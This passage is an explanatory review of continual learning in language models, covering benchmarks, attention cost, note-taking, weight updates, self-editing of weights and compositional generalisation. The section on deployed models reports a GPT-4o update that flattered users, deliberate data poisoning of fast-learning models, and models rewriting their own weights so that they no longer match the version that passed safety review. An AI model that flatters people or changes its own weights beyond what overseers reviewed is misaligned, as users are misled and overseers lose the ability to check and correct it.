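*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses sequences of different problems that share a hidden structure. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. Table and column names are cryptic, and prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more by using fewer, so remembering how the database works helps. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, which makes some of what the agent has learned wrong.

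Each system runs twice, once carrying its history forward and once with a reset before every problem. The gain is the difference between the two scores as a share of the room for improvement above the reset score. A system that scores 0.2 out of 1 with resets and 0.4 without them has a gain of (0.4 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 25%. Because both runs use the same model, ability alone cannot produce a high gain.

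The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page shows modest gains. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 24% with its whole history in the context window and 18% with a notepad. GPT-5.4 gained 19% with its whole history and 8%, at more than three times the cost, with ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons. With Mem0, which automatically extracts facts and retrieves the most relevant ones, GPT-5.4 gained 22% but scored lower than with its full history. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often kept mistaken early beliefs despite feedback or relied too heavily on the most recent problems. The newest models on the leaderboard are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7.

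The October 2026 exam by Zhao and colleagues is closer to ordinary professional work. More than 50 experts wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 job roles and have five levels each. In one task, a chip team uses an old version of an open-source processor core. The agent first lists the changes in newer versions, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts a fix to the old core, prepares a security review and finally writes a notice to customers about the defects. Later levels draw on files and findings from earlier ones. To pass a level, a submission must meet every item on a checklist, which averages 19 items at the first level and 37 at the fifth. If the agent fails a level, the task ends and the remaining levels count as failed.

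Zhao and colleagues tested 17 configurations of 11 models and four harnesses, with frozen weights. Each configuration worked through all the tasks in one fixed order and kept its notes and skill files throughout. In the first trial, the agent could submit once per level. In the second, an agent whose submission failed was told which checklist category the problem was in and could revise its work once. The table shows some of the results.

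| Harness and model | Levels passed, one submission | Levels passed, feedback and one revision | All five levels passed, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 42.2% | 47.7% | 23.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 40.2% | 19.2% |
| Hermes-Agent, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.3% | 33.7% | 15.8% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6-Sol | 27.8% | 33.2% | 17.5% |
| Hermes-Agent, Qwen3.8-Max | 25.7% | 26.7% | 2.5% |
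| Hermes-Agent, GLM 5.3 | 22.5% | 24.0% | 5.0% |
| OpenClaw, GLM 5.3 | 6.2% | 11.5% | 2.5% |

Feedback and the second attempt raised the share of levels passed in 16 of the 17 configurations, by a median of 5.3 percentage points. Results also depended on the harness, since the six models that ran in both Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw passed an average of 28.2% of levels with feedback in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw.

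It is hard to tell from these scores how much any system learned. Failing a level forfeits the levels after it, so a system that passed 76% of the levels it reached, and carried nothing from one to the next, would pass about 47% of all levels and finish a quarter of the tasks. Those figures are very close to the best result. The second trial also combines feedback with an extra attempt, which would help even a system with no memory. Zhao and colleagues note that wiping the harness before each task would isolate the effect of stored knowledge, but they did not run that comparison. The exam therefore shows that these systems still found long chains of professional work difficult, but not how much of the difficulty lies in learning.

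The results also predate the strongest models. Zhao and colleagues did not test Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which already appear on Snorkel AI's other leaderboards. Newer models do not always score higher on this exam, though. With feedback, Gemini Flash 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 passed 23.5%, 33.7% and 30.7% of levels in the same harness.

### What a long context costs

Keeping the whole history in the context window worked well in tests by Asawa and colleagues, where the longest sequence had 120 problems. An agent that works for years would need a far longer window, and the computation required for attention grows much faster than the window's length.

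For every token, the network computes three rows of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. The output of attention for token i is a weighted average of the values:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ)

The product qᵢ·kⱼ measures how well token j's key matches token i's query, and the network computes it for every pair of tokens. A million tokens make about 10¹² pairs and a billion make 10¹⁸, so a text a thousand times longer needs a million times as many comparisons. In a language model each token looks only at earlier ones, which halves both figures. The software can save the keys and values of text it has already processed, so that each new token needs only one comparison per earlier token. With a billion tokens of history, that is still a billion comparisons in every attention unit of every layer for each token of the answer.

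Faster exact methods exist, but they help mainly when the rows are very short. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) gives an algorithm whose time grows roughly as n^(2−2/(k+1)) for n tokens, where k is half the length of a row, rounded down. With rows of four numbers, the time grows as n^(4/3), which is a very large saving. With rows of 64 numbers, a common size, the exponent is about 1.94. At a million tokens this would cut the comparisons by a factor of only 2.3, and the algorithm's overheads would outweigh that saving.

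### What the refuted hypothesis had supported

In 2022 Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde proved that computing attention, even approximately, takes time roughly quadratic in the number of tokens, n, unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is false. In 2023 Alman and Song showed that an almost linear method exists if the numbers in the queries and keys stay well below √(log n), which is about 4 for a million tokens, but that, assuming SETH, no such method exists once they reach that size.

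k-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for N variables that satisfy a list of clauses with at most k variables each. SETH is the hypothesis that, as k grows, no algorithm for k-SAT can do substantially better than trying all 2^N settings. It is connected to attention through a simpler problem, orthogonal vectors, which is to find two rows of 0s and 1s, one from each of two lists, that never have a 1 in the same position. To turn k-SAT into this problem, one splits the variables into two halves and lists all 2^(N/2) settings of each half. Each setting becomes a row with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the setting already satisfies the clause and 1 if it does not. Two rows, one from each list, together solve the formula exactly when no position holds a 1 in both.

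With n rows in each list, checking all pairs takes about n² = 2^N steps. A method that took n^1.9 steps would therefore solve k-SAT in about 2^(0.95N) steps for every k, and SETH would be false. The second half of the argument connects orthogonal vectors to attention. Attention gives most weight to the keys that best match a query, so with a suitable encoding an orthogonal pair shows up in the output. A fast method for attention would therefore find such pairs quickly.

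The algorithms that refuted SETH in October 2026 remove the reason for believing that orthogonal vectors is hard. But Chukhin (2026) points out in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that the reduction goes only from satisfiability to orthogonal vectors, and that the new algorithms are not known to give a faster method for orthogonal vectors. One obstacle is that the obvious way to translate two arbitrary lists back into a formula needs longer clauses as the lists grow, while the new algorithms' guarantee covers only clauses of a fixed length.

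The link from orthogonal vectors to attention is still valid. Huang and Chen state the result of Duman Keles and colleagues directly under the hypothesis that the orthogonal vectors problem takes nearly quadratic time. That hypothesis remains open. The main evidence for it now is that the best known algorithms beat exhaustive search only slightly, by a margin that shrinks as the rows get longer.

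Theorists have started looking for new support for the quadratic barriers. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) replaces SETH with a hypothesis about formulas with longer clauses, and recovers the barriers for several sequence-comparison problems, such as edit distance. Chukhin proves without any such hypothesis that circuits of any fixed depth need close to n² gates to find an orthogonal pair, provided the rows are long enough. This bound does not cover ordinary programs, which are not restricted to a fixed depth.

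Even an unconditional proof would only establish how much computation is needed for every token to attend to every other. It would not limit what an agent can remember. A system that retrieves twenty relevant pages from a billion tokens of records never performs that operation on the whole archive. It can't guarantee that the model has seen everything relevant, so its retrieval and note-taking have to be good.

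### Would better notes be enough?

The argument that notes, retrieval and long contexts can replace learning starts from the observation that most learning on the job is about an employer's conventions, customers and past mistakes. One deployment produces too little of this information to train on, but most of it is easy to write down. If half of a million-token window is free for permanent notes and an agent adds 2,000 tokens a day, the notes take 250 days to fill the space. Details can go into searchable files, with the notes only pointing to them. The developer will probably release a new model before the space runs out, and that model can use the existing notes and condense them.

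Tablan and colleagues' results support the claim about inheritance. Mistral Large averaged 0.289 when it could read rules written by Claude Sonnet 5, and 0.170 with its own. Claude Sonnet 5 also improved, from 0.248 to 0.314, when it could read the rules of the much weaker Mistral Large. Changes to a model's weights do not transfer to a different model in this way.

Developers can also train models to write better notes. They could have one copy of a model finish a task and write notes, give the notes to a fresh copy working on a related task, and reward the model according to how well the fresh copy does, with a penalty for long notes. Mixing in unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore a note. If poor notes are the main obstacle, this is an engineering gap that the usual training methods should narrow.

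The objection to replacing learning with notes and retrieval is that learning involves more than storing facts. Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that models now have more trouble using earlier learning to help later learning than they do with forgetting. Someone who has learned hundreds of mathematical concepts picks up the next one faster, and the new concept may improve their understanding of the old ones. Language models have trained on a huge number of tasks, yet they do not learn an unfamiliar field as efficiently or reliably as that preparation would suggest. They often learn well from examples within a single context, but there is no general method for carrying what they learned beyond it.

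The experiments fit this diagnosis. The banking agents got better at tasks they had seen but no better at new ones, though each task depended on a separate rule, so there was little to transfer. The sequences that Asawa and colleagues built share a structure, yet the best systems achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement on them. So some transfer occurs through text alone, but much less than the tasks allow.

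Lampinen leaves open whether that calls for a new kind of system. Notes and retrieval might be enough if their contents were also trained into the weights, in which case the main obstacle would be the cost and difficulty of updating a model often, or separately for each user. Or the problem may be the sharp division between what a model learns in context and what training puts into its weights. Brains have no such division, since synapses change over periods ranging from milliseconds to a lifetime. Lampinen adds that a model may not need to learn as efficiently as a mathematician to make discoveries in mathematics.

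## What happens when deployed models keep changing their weights?

Andrew Lampinen suggests that notes might replace learning if training also put their contents into the weights. That would require continuing to train a model that people already use. Researchers do this in several ways, which differ in how long a change lasts and in what drives it, which can be the text itself, the model's own notes or a score for each answer.

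### Weights that change while the model reads

Test-time training updates a model's weights in the middle of a task. The software splits a long input into chunks and, after each one, takes a small training step whose target comes from the text itself, so nobody has to supply a right answer. The next chunk runs through the changed weights, which hold a trace of the earlier text. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington et al., 2026) tested a version called In-place TTT on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion weights. This version used chunks of 4,096 tokens and updated weights in only every sixth layer. The software undid the updates before the next input, so they carried nothing from one document to another.

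Titans, which Google researchers published in December 2024, builds the idea into the network's design by adding a small memory network whose weights keep changing while the model runs. The memory receives a key k and a value v for each token, as in attention, and learns to predict the value from the key. Suppose the memory has a single weight w, which starts at 0, and predicts w·k. For the pair k = 1, v = 2, its error is 2. A training step that corrects half the error moves w to 1. If the same pair comes back, the error is only 1 and w moves to 1.5. Surprising text therefore changes the memory much more than familiar text does. Each step also shrinks the weights slightly, so old contents fade.

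Reading from such a memory takes the same amount of computation however long the text has been, while attention takes more as the text grows. But the memory has a fixed size, and new contents can overwrite old ones. The Titans experiments used models with 170 million to 760 million weights, far fewer than commercial models have.

In 2025, members of the same group generalised the idea as Nested Learning. They divide a network's weights into sets that change at different speeds, some with every token and others rarely, so the slow sets can hold lasting knowledge. HOPE, the model they built this way, predicted text somewhat better than a standard Transformer in their own comparison. Later work by Behrouz and colleagues, which *HERD* (2026) cites, moves the contents of fast memories into stable weights.

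### Training on notes and on scores

In self-distillation, a model learns to answer without a note as it did with the note in front of it. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, turn this into a cycle:

1. The deployed model works as usual, and the software logs what it did and how the environment responded.
2. The model reads the logs one at a time and writes down general lessons, adding to those it already has.
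3. The software cuts a log off at some point, and the model continues from there without the lessons. A frozen copy sees the same text plus the lessons and gives its own probabilities for each token of the continuation.
4. Training pulls the model's probabilities towards the copy's, and the updated model goes back into use.

At each token, training reduces Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the model's probability for a possible token and q is the probability from a copy that has the lesson. Suppose the lesson is that a client pays in euros. The copy gives the euro sign 90% and the dollar sign 10%, while the model gives them 20% and 80%. The sum is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1), or about 1.36, and it reaches zero only when the model also gives 90% and 10%. Nobody has to grade an answer, which matters because real environments usually return text, such as an error message, rather than a score.

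Dong and colleagues tested the cycle with models of 1.7 to 8 billion weights on two text games, Frozen Lake and Sokoban, whose rules the models had to discover by playing. Adding more lessons to the context raised the pass rate at first, but then it levelled off. Distilling the lessons into the weights raised the pass rate above that plateau, and the next round started from the higher level. On Frozen Lake, answers shrank to about 70% of their original length by the third round. Each round used 1,280 or 6,400 samples of play, which is a lot for games with so few rules.

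Training a model on material it wrote itself can also make it worse. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had a model write its own training examples and choose its training settings. El Español's *Hito del MIT con una inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports that the model's performance on earlier tasks fell considerably as these self-edits accumulated.

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer. Developers usually have the model attempt the same problem several times and reinforce the attempts that beat the average, but a live customer makes each request only once. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that learns from single attempts. One chip answers requests and stores each conversation with a score from a checking program. Another chip draws random batches from the store and makes high-scoring answers more likely.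 Because an earlier version of the model produced the stored conversations, a limit on each training step stops them from pulling the model too far. Training changes only a small add-on to the weights, called a LoRA adapter, which the server swaps in while it runs.

The test gave Qwen3-8B system prompts with several complex rules. Another model tried to persuade it to break them, and adapted as Qwen3-8B improved. There were 100 scenarios in five blocks.

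| Method | Rules kept on all blocks, at the end | Rules kept on blocks not yet seen | Loss on earlier blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 27.2% | – | – |
| Past examples in the context | 24.1% | 28.3% | 8.9 points |
| REINFORCE++ (score only) | 43.9% | 37.0% | 8.3 points |
| PPO (score only) | 49.0% | 37.6% | 5.4 points |
| SDPO (self-distillation from written feedback) | 75.2% | 61.2% | 4.2 points |

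The figures for unseen blocks are the fairer measure, because the final score includes scenarios the model had trained on. By either measure, changing the weights worked better than putting past examples in the context. Reusing each conversation also helped. With REINFORCE++, performance improved as the system kept conversations for up to 25 updates, but collapsed when it kept them longer. The experiment covers one model and one task with an automatic checker, which most jobs lack.

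*Continual-ARC* (2026) compares harnesses and weight training with the same score on 200 task instances. Most harnesses did not learn measurably, while a weight-training method called DAgger learned to solve new tasks. DAgger needs a stronger model to act as teacher and reveal its reasoning, so part of its advantage comes from better information.

### Different changes need different updates

Harrington and colleagues compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched off. GEPA rewrites the prompt by trial and error, and ACE keeps the kind of playbook described earlier. Four methods change the weights: ordinary fine-tuning, a self-distillation method called SDFT, and two reinforcement-learning methods called GRPO and SDPO. SDPO here learns from pairs of better and worse answers, unlike the method of the same name that Fallah and colleagues used. Cartridges trains a block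 of numbers that the frozen model reads before each input. The eighth method is In-place TTT. In each stage, the four weight-changing methods trained for about 16 steps on 500 examples.

The researchers first gave the model three unrelated subjects in turn: using software tools, finance and biology. GEPA gained almost 40 points on finance and lost nearly all of them after the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting score on all three. During each new stage, SDFT also trains the model to stay close to its own earlier answers, much like the replay by Marek and colleagues. Some of GEPA's loss may be due only to formatting, because an answer in the wrong format scored zero and each subject used a different format.

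Harrington and colleagues trained month by month on facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and also tested facts that had stayed the same. SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, at 0.24, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO gained 6.2 points in the second month and averaged a little above the untrained model.

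The quiz was poor, however. One item asks for the "twinned administrative body" of São Paulo and expects the answer Buenos Aires, although a large city can have many twins. Harrington and colleagues therefore removed edits that changed only wording or formatting, restricted the quiz to facts with a single answer, and gave partial credit. After these changes, the damage to unchanged facts largely vanished. Ordinary fine-tuning and SDFT learned none of the changed facts but did not harm the others. SDPO and GRPO reached about 0.22 on the last month, against 0.17 for the untrained model on SDPO's comparison. The better test therefore does not support the claim that self-distillation corrupts old knowledge, but self-distillation still failed to learn new facts. That makes sense, since training a model to keep its old answers also preserves the ones that have become wrong.

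In another test, the model had to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on the filings for 2015 to 2020 in order. GRPO did badly, as expected when the reward is mostly luck. SDFT's accuracy on years it had not yet trained on rose from around 50% before training to about 62%. But each year had only 50 test filings, and someone guessing would get 31 or more right about 6% of the time, so this is weak evidence that SDFT had learned anything about companies.

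In a copy of Gmail, agents worked through chains of tasks, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying the renamed label to an email. A playbook of notes raised the success of a 32-billion-weight model on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model on a larger model's successful runs raised its success from 0% to 40.0%, but it completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains. With both methods, success still fell as the chains grew longer.

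Harrington and colleagues conclude that different kinds of change need different kinds of update. Their explanation is more convincing than their exact ranking of methods, which rests on one mid-sized model, short training and small test sets. Keeping a model close to its earlier state preserves its skills but slows corrections. Reinforcement learning can make corrections if someone can check the answers, but with noisy rewards it also reinforces behaviour that was rewarded by chance. A single update rule would handle some of these changes badly, so a deployed system would need a way to identify which kind of change it was facing.

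### Models that edit weights directly

All these methods calculate changes by some form of training. In November 2026 several groups reported that language models had read a network's weights and rewritten them with code. Rikiya Takehi of MIT and colleagues began this work with a blog post about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They gave Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion weights that often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. Astra could run the small model on up to 50 batches of practice problems but could not train it.

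Kundu (2026) reports in *Same Fix, Different Weights* that Astra traced the loops to one direction in the numbers that pass between layers and removed it from parts of two layers. This changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the token limit fell from 93.0% to 33.1%.

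Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5, which raised the score from 6.7% to 58.1% in a different way. Claude made the small model's choice of next token more random, which helps to break loops, and adjusted how likely the model was to produce the word "Wait" and the marker that ends its reasoning. The added randomness alone brought the score to between 20.9% and 22.1%, nearly a third of the gain. Neither Astra nor Claude could improve Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops. The edits therefore removed a fault that had kept the small model from using abilities it already had.

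Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, tested whether a model could do this to itself. They gave four sizes of Qwen3.5 access to their own weights, graded answers to practice mathematics problems, and a Python session that blocked all training. Each model could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit, then submit or withdraw it.

Only the largest model, with 27 billion weights, improved. In an early session it found that 80.5% of its answers ran out of tokens but that 96% of the finished ones were correct. It compared its internal states on finished and unfinished answers, identified a direction u that separated them, and replaced each output matrix W in layer 8 with W − 0.05·u·uᵀ·W. This shrinks the part of the layer's output along u by 5% and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if the output were two numbers and u pointed along the first,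 (2, 5) would become (1.9, 5). Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

Fan and colleagues then added a check on reserved problems before each submission and ran eight more sessions. The model withdrew its edit in five of them. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), two of the three submitted edits raised accuracy by 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant, and 4.0 points. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points, to 63.8%, by increasing one constant in every layer of a certain type. As with Astra's edit, fewer answers ran out of tokens.

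Fan and colleagues say that the accuracy of the model in use rose and never fell over the eight sessions. But every session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one, and three gains of different sizes would appear in increasing order one time in six by chance. The gains of 4.0 and 6.6 points are large compared with the measurement noise, so they are evidence that the model can sometimes repair a fault in itself, but not that the repairs accumulate.

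The smaller models failed in different ways. The 2-billion-weight model made no edits. The 4-billion model added random noise to its weights, but every edit broke it and it withdrew them all. The 9-billion model also tried random changes, submitted one and fell from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues infer that the ability emerges with scale, though each size below 27 billion had only one session on its own weights.

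A separate test shows more clearly that the 27-billion-parameter model could find a fault by measurement. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with noise, and the copy then solved nothing. The undamaged model examined the copy, found a weight in one matrix 1,397 times as large as that matrix's typical weight, and capped the outliers there and in 19 other matrices. The copy's accuracy rose to 33.0%, against 58.5% for the original. Capping only the first matrix would have raised it to 55.0%, so the unnecessary caps on the other 19 removed much of the benefit.

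Other researchers have tested how far this skill extends. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) covers six tasks. For each, an editing model saw sixteen examples, could run the target model at most fifty times, and had to edit the target's weights so that it did the task without examples. The edits matched fine-tuning. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, set 42 harder and more varied tasks. Frontier agents could read small networks and write working control policies without running them, but they could not reliably patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.535 out of 1 overall.

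A better score after an edit also doesn't prove that the editor understood the network. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that a model may find a useful edit by search, trying changes until one works. Fazl Barez of Oxford University, quoted by Hindustan Times, thinks Astra probably succeeded because its training data included people's earlier experiments of this kind. Search and imitation may be enough for practical repairs, but they are less likely to give a model a new skill whose location in the weights nobody has studied.

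### Why developers still freeze the weights

Even where updating works, developers have other reasons to freeze weights, including the cost of storing private copies. What a model learns about one company's clients is useless to other companies and may be confidential, so it belongs in a private copy. A model with 27 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes, so private copies for a million users would take up 54 petabytes. Adapters need much less storage. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights, while a typical adapter stores the change to it as two thin matrices with 262,144 numbers in total, or 1.6% as many.

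Handling many requests at once also saves money. For each forward pass, a chip reads the weights from memory and applies them to every request in the batch, so 64 users can share one read. If all 64 have different weights, the chip needs 64 reads. With adapters, the users can share the large matrices, but the server must still track the add-ons and apply the right one to each request. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) explores a cheaper arrangement, in which all users share one frozen model and each skill is a short trained block of numbers placed in front of the input. For example, if the frozen model scores 40%, a specially trained version 60% and the frozen model with the block 55%, the block has recovered 75% of the gain. Requests for different skills can then share the same weight reads, although each carries some extra input.

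One shared model that learns from all its users avoids the need for private copies, and at least one product has worked this way. In September 2025 the code editor Cursor described training its autocomplete model on whether users accepted or rejected its suggestions. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next took between 1.5 and 2 hours. Autocomplete suits this method unusually well because users respond to each suggestion immediately and can dismiss a bad one with a keystroke. With legal or medical advice, it may take months to find out whether an answer was right.

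Feedback from users can also teach a model the wrong thing without anyone attacking it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter people, and it partly blamed a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Harrington and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately steer a fast-learning model towards false beliefs by feeding it chosen data. The same attack works on notes, but a person can open the file and delete the false line. A false belief in the weights is harder to remove because it is spread over many numbers that the model also uses for other things.

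Updating can also break a model. When Harrington and colleagues ran ordinary fine-tuning with a step size ten times the one they finally chose, the model collapsed in roughly one stage. They could start again with a smaller step, but a service that learns from its customers would need to detect the collapse before customers noticed it, and keep the previous weights so it could restore them.

Safety testing is the hardest of these problems to solve with more hardware. Developers test a particular set of weights, and as The Rio Times points out, a self-edited model is no longer the version that passed review. Fan and colleagues note that their edits are short programs, which people can read and undo. But they measured accuracy and unfinished answers, not whether an edited model still refused dangerous requests. They recommend that people evaluate every self-made model for safety and confirm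 it before use. On a two-hour cycle, that would mean twelve safety reviews a day. HERD reduces the burden by letting the harness choose which lessons to train into the weights and by capping how far each update may move the model. But a small change can still matter, since Astra multiplied a small model's score by six using only 0.016% of the weights.

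## Can neural networks combine known parts in new ways?

A new skill is more useful to a system that can combine it with the skills it already has. Someone who learns the word "photocopy" understands "photocopy it twice" and "photocopy it after you sign it" without an example of either. If a network needed separate training on every combination, no method of updating its weights could cover them all, since there are about 75 million ways to choose just 5 parts out of 100.

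Linguists call a language compositional if the meaning of an expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and the way they fit together. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, express this as an equation, which in simpler notation is:

m(a ∘ b) = m(a) • m(b)

Here m gives the meaning of an expression, ∘ joins two expressions, and • is the matching operation on their meanings. If "jump" means the action JUMP and "twice" means doing something two times, "jump twice" has to mean JUMP JUMP.

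*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) defines compositional generalisation exactly for families of tasks in which each task combines up to K parts, or modules. The number of tasks grows exponentially with K. A network generalises compositionally if mastering a training set that grows more slowly than the number of tasks is enough for it to perform correctly on the whole family.

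### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A symbolic system explains this because it stores "John", "loves" and "Mary" as separate symbols and builds both thoughts with the same rule. Neural networks learn associations between patterns of activity, and that design allows a network to learn one of these thoughts without the other.

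A designer could choose the weights so that a network always handled both. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that such a network would merely implement a symbolic system, as transistors implement a computer program, and that the symbols and rules would explain its behaviour. On their view, networks therefore either lack systematicity or add nothing to the symbolic account.

Some critics replied that people are less rule-bound than Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed, and others that more sophisticated networks can be systematic (Lake and Baroni, 2023, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*). The dilemma is about how to explain the human mind, whereas an engineer would be happy with a network that implements rules. The part that matters for AI is the prediction that ordinary networks with ordinary training will not be systematic, which experiments can test.

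### SCAN and COGS

In *Generalization without systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands into actions. It has 20,910 commands built from 13 words. For example, "jump around right" means turning right and jumping, four times in a row. Lake and Baroni used SCAN to test recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time.

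After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the others right. Lake and Baroni then removed every command containing "jump" from the training data, except "jump" on its own. The networks still saw commands such as "walk twice" and "run twice". On the removed commands, the best network scored 1.2%.

The same experiment with "turn left" gave 90.3%. The networks had seen the action for turning left in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", but had seen JUMP only on its own. Adding 8 longer "jump" commands to the training data raised the score to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. The networks could recombine words, but only after seeing a new word used in many examples, which a person would not need. They also did badly on commands that required more actions than any in training, scoring at most 20.8%.

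In COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, a network translates English sentences into logical statements. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes statements that x₁ is a hedgehog, x₄ is the cake, and x₂ is an eating event in which x₁ eats x₄. Some test items put a known word in a new position. For example, the training data might contain "hedgehog" only as a subject, and the test might include "The baby liked the hedgehog". Others put a known structure in a new position. In training, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" are always objects, but the test includes "The pizza in the oven burned". According to An and Du, early Transformers scored 96–99% on familiar kinds of sentence and 16–35% on new combinations.

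Bastings, Baroni and colleagues questioned SCAN in *Jump to better conclusions* (2018). They reversed the test, so that networks had to turn actions back into commands, and found that success on the original did not guarantee success on the reversal. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), networks also did not learn the rules in a follow-up to SCAN by Loula and colleagues, which used only familiar words in new arrangements. *-CFQ* (2020) enlarged a test that uses questions about a database, and found that new combinations remained hard at every training size, although more data kept helping.

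### Practice at combining

Lake and Baroni's 2023 study generated 100,000 miniature languages with random rules and trained a Transformer with 1.4 million weights on them, whereas ordinary training uses one language in which each word keeps its meaning. For each language, the network saw up to 14 instructions with their answers and then had to carry out new instructions. Because every word changed its meaning from one language to the next, the network could reduce its error only by learning to work out meanings from the examples and combine them.

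Lake and Baroni then froze the weights and tested the network on a new language in which "wif" meant a green circle, "dax" a red one and "lug" a blue one. In the examples, "wif blicket dax" gave green, red, green and "dax kiki lug" gave blue, red, so "kiki" swaps the two sides. The network had to work out that "wif blicket dax kiki lug" gives blue, green, red, green. Twenty-five people who took the same test were right 80.7% of the time, and the network 82.4%. On answers longer than any in the examples, the people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. The network's scores come from the most systematic of ten training runs. Lake and Baroni had also mixed typical human mistakes into the training answers, so the network's resemblance to people is partly deliberate.

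Similar practice cut the error on SCAN's "jump" test from 99.27% to 0.22%, and the error on COGS items with words in new positions from 6.08% to 0.87%. Lake and Baroni created the practice languages for these tests by swapping the meanings of words of the same type, which built strong clues about which words behave alike into the training. The network still failed completely on SCAN's longer answers and on the three COGS tests with new sentence structures.

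This disproves the claim that a standard network cannot be systematic at all. But Lake and Baroni themselves conclude that practice helps with new problems that resemble the practice problems, and doesn't extend to kinds of combination the network never practised.

### Which combinations must training contain?

Redhardt and colleagues asked whether a plain network could combine known parts in new ways without such special training if it and its training set were large enough. Each of their modules was a table of weights. To make a task, they picked a few modules, multiplied each by a strength between 0.5 and 1.0, and added them up. The sum became the weights of a small network, whose output was the right answer. The network being tested received an input and a description of the task, and had to produce the same output. With 16 modules, three of them in use and six possible strengths, there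 are 560 × 216, or about 121,000, tasks.

Feedforward networks without attention achieved an R² between 0.95 and 1.00 on tasks they had not been trained on, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. This held for six ways of describing the task, including a sentence and a set of worked examples. The number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Larger networks generalised better, although their extra weights would also have let them memorise more.

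Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a network can approximate the whole family to within an error ε with a number of neurons proportional to 1/√ε + M, where M is the number of modules. Doubling the modules from 16 to 32 raises the number of three-module tasks from about 121,000 to 1.07 million but only doubles the M term. A general solution is therefore far smaller than a memorised one. The proof does not show that training will find the general solution, and the only evidence that it often does comes from the experiments.

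Some training sets lack the information needed to generalize to new combinations. If modules 1 to 8 appear only with each other, and so do modules 9 to 16, several families of tasks fit the training data equally well but differ on mixtures of the two groups. No learner could tell from the data alone which family is right. This is a limit in principle, but it comes from the data rather than the network. In the experiments, scores fell when the training data had this gap and also when a few modules were rare, but not when a few modules were unusually common. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found much the same in vision models, where the variety of combinations mattered rather than the amount of data.

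In the successful networks, a simple linear formula applied to internal activity could recover which modules a task used. In networks that failed, deeper layers had lost this information, even when the input listed the modules outright. An and Du tried to produce such structure by penalising a small Transformer when its internal state for "jump twice" did not follow from its states for "jump" and "twice". This gave a statistically significant but limited improvement on new combinations when the training data contained noise.

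### Combinations that are new only in name

A combination can be missing from the training data without requiring the model to do anything new. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much this matters. The researchers trained small Transformers to apply a sequence of functions to a string of letters. Sort puts the letters in alphabetical order, filter keeps only the vowels, and mode returns the most frequent letter.

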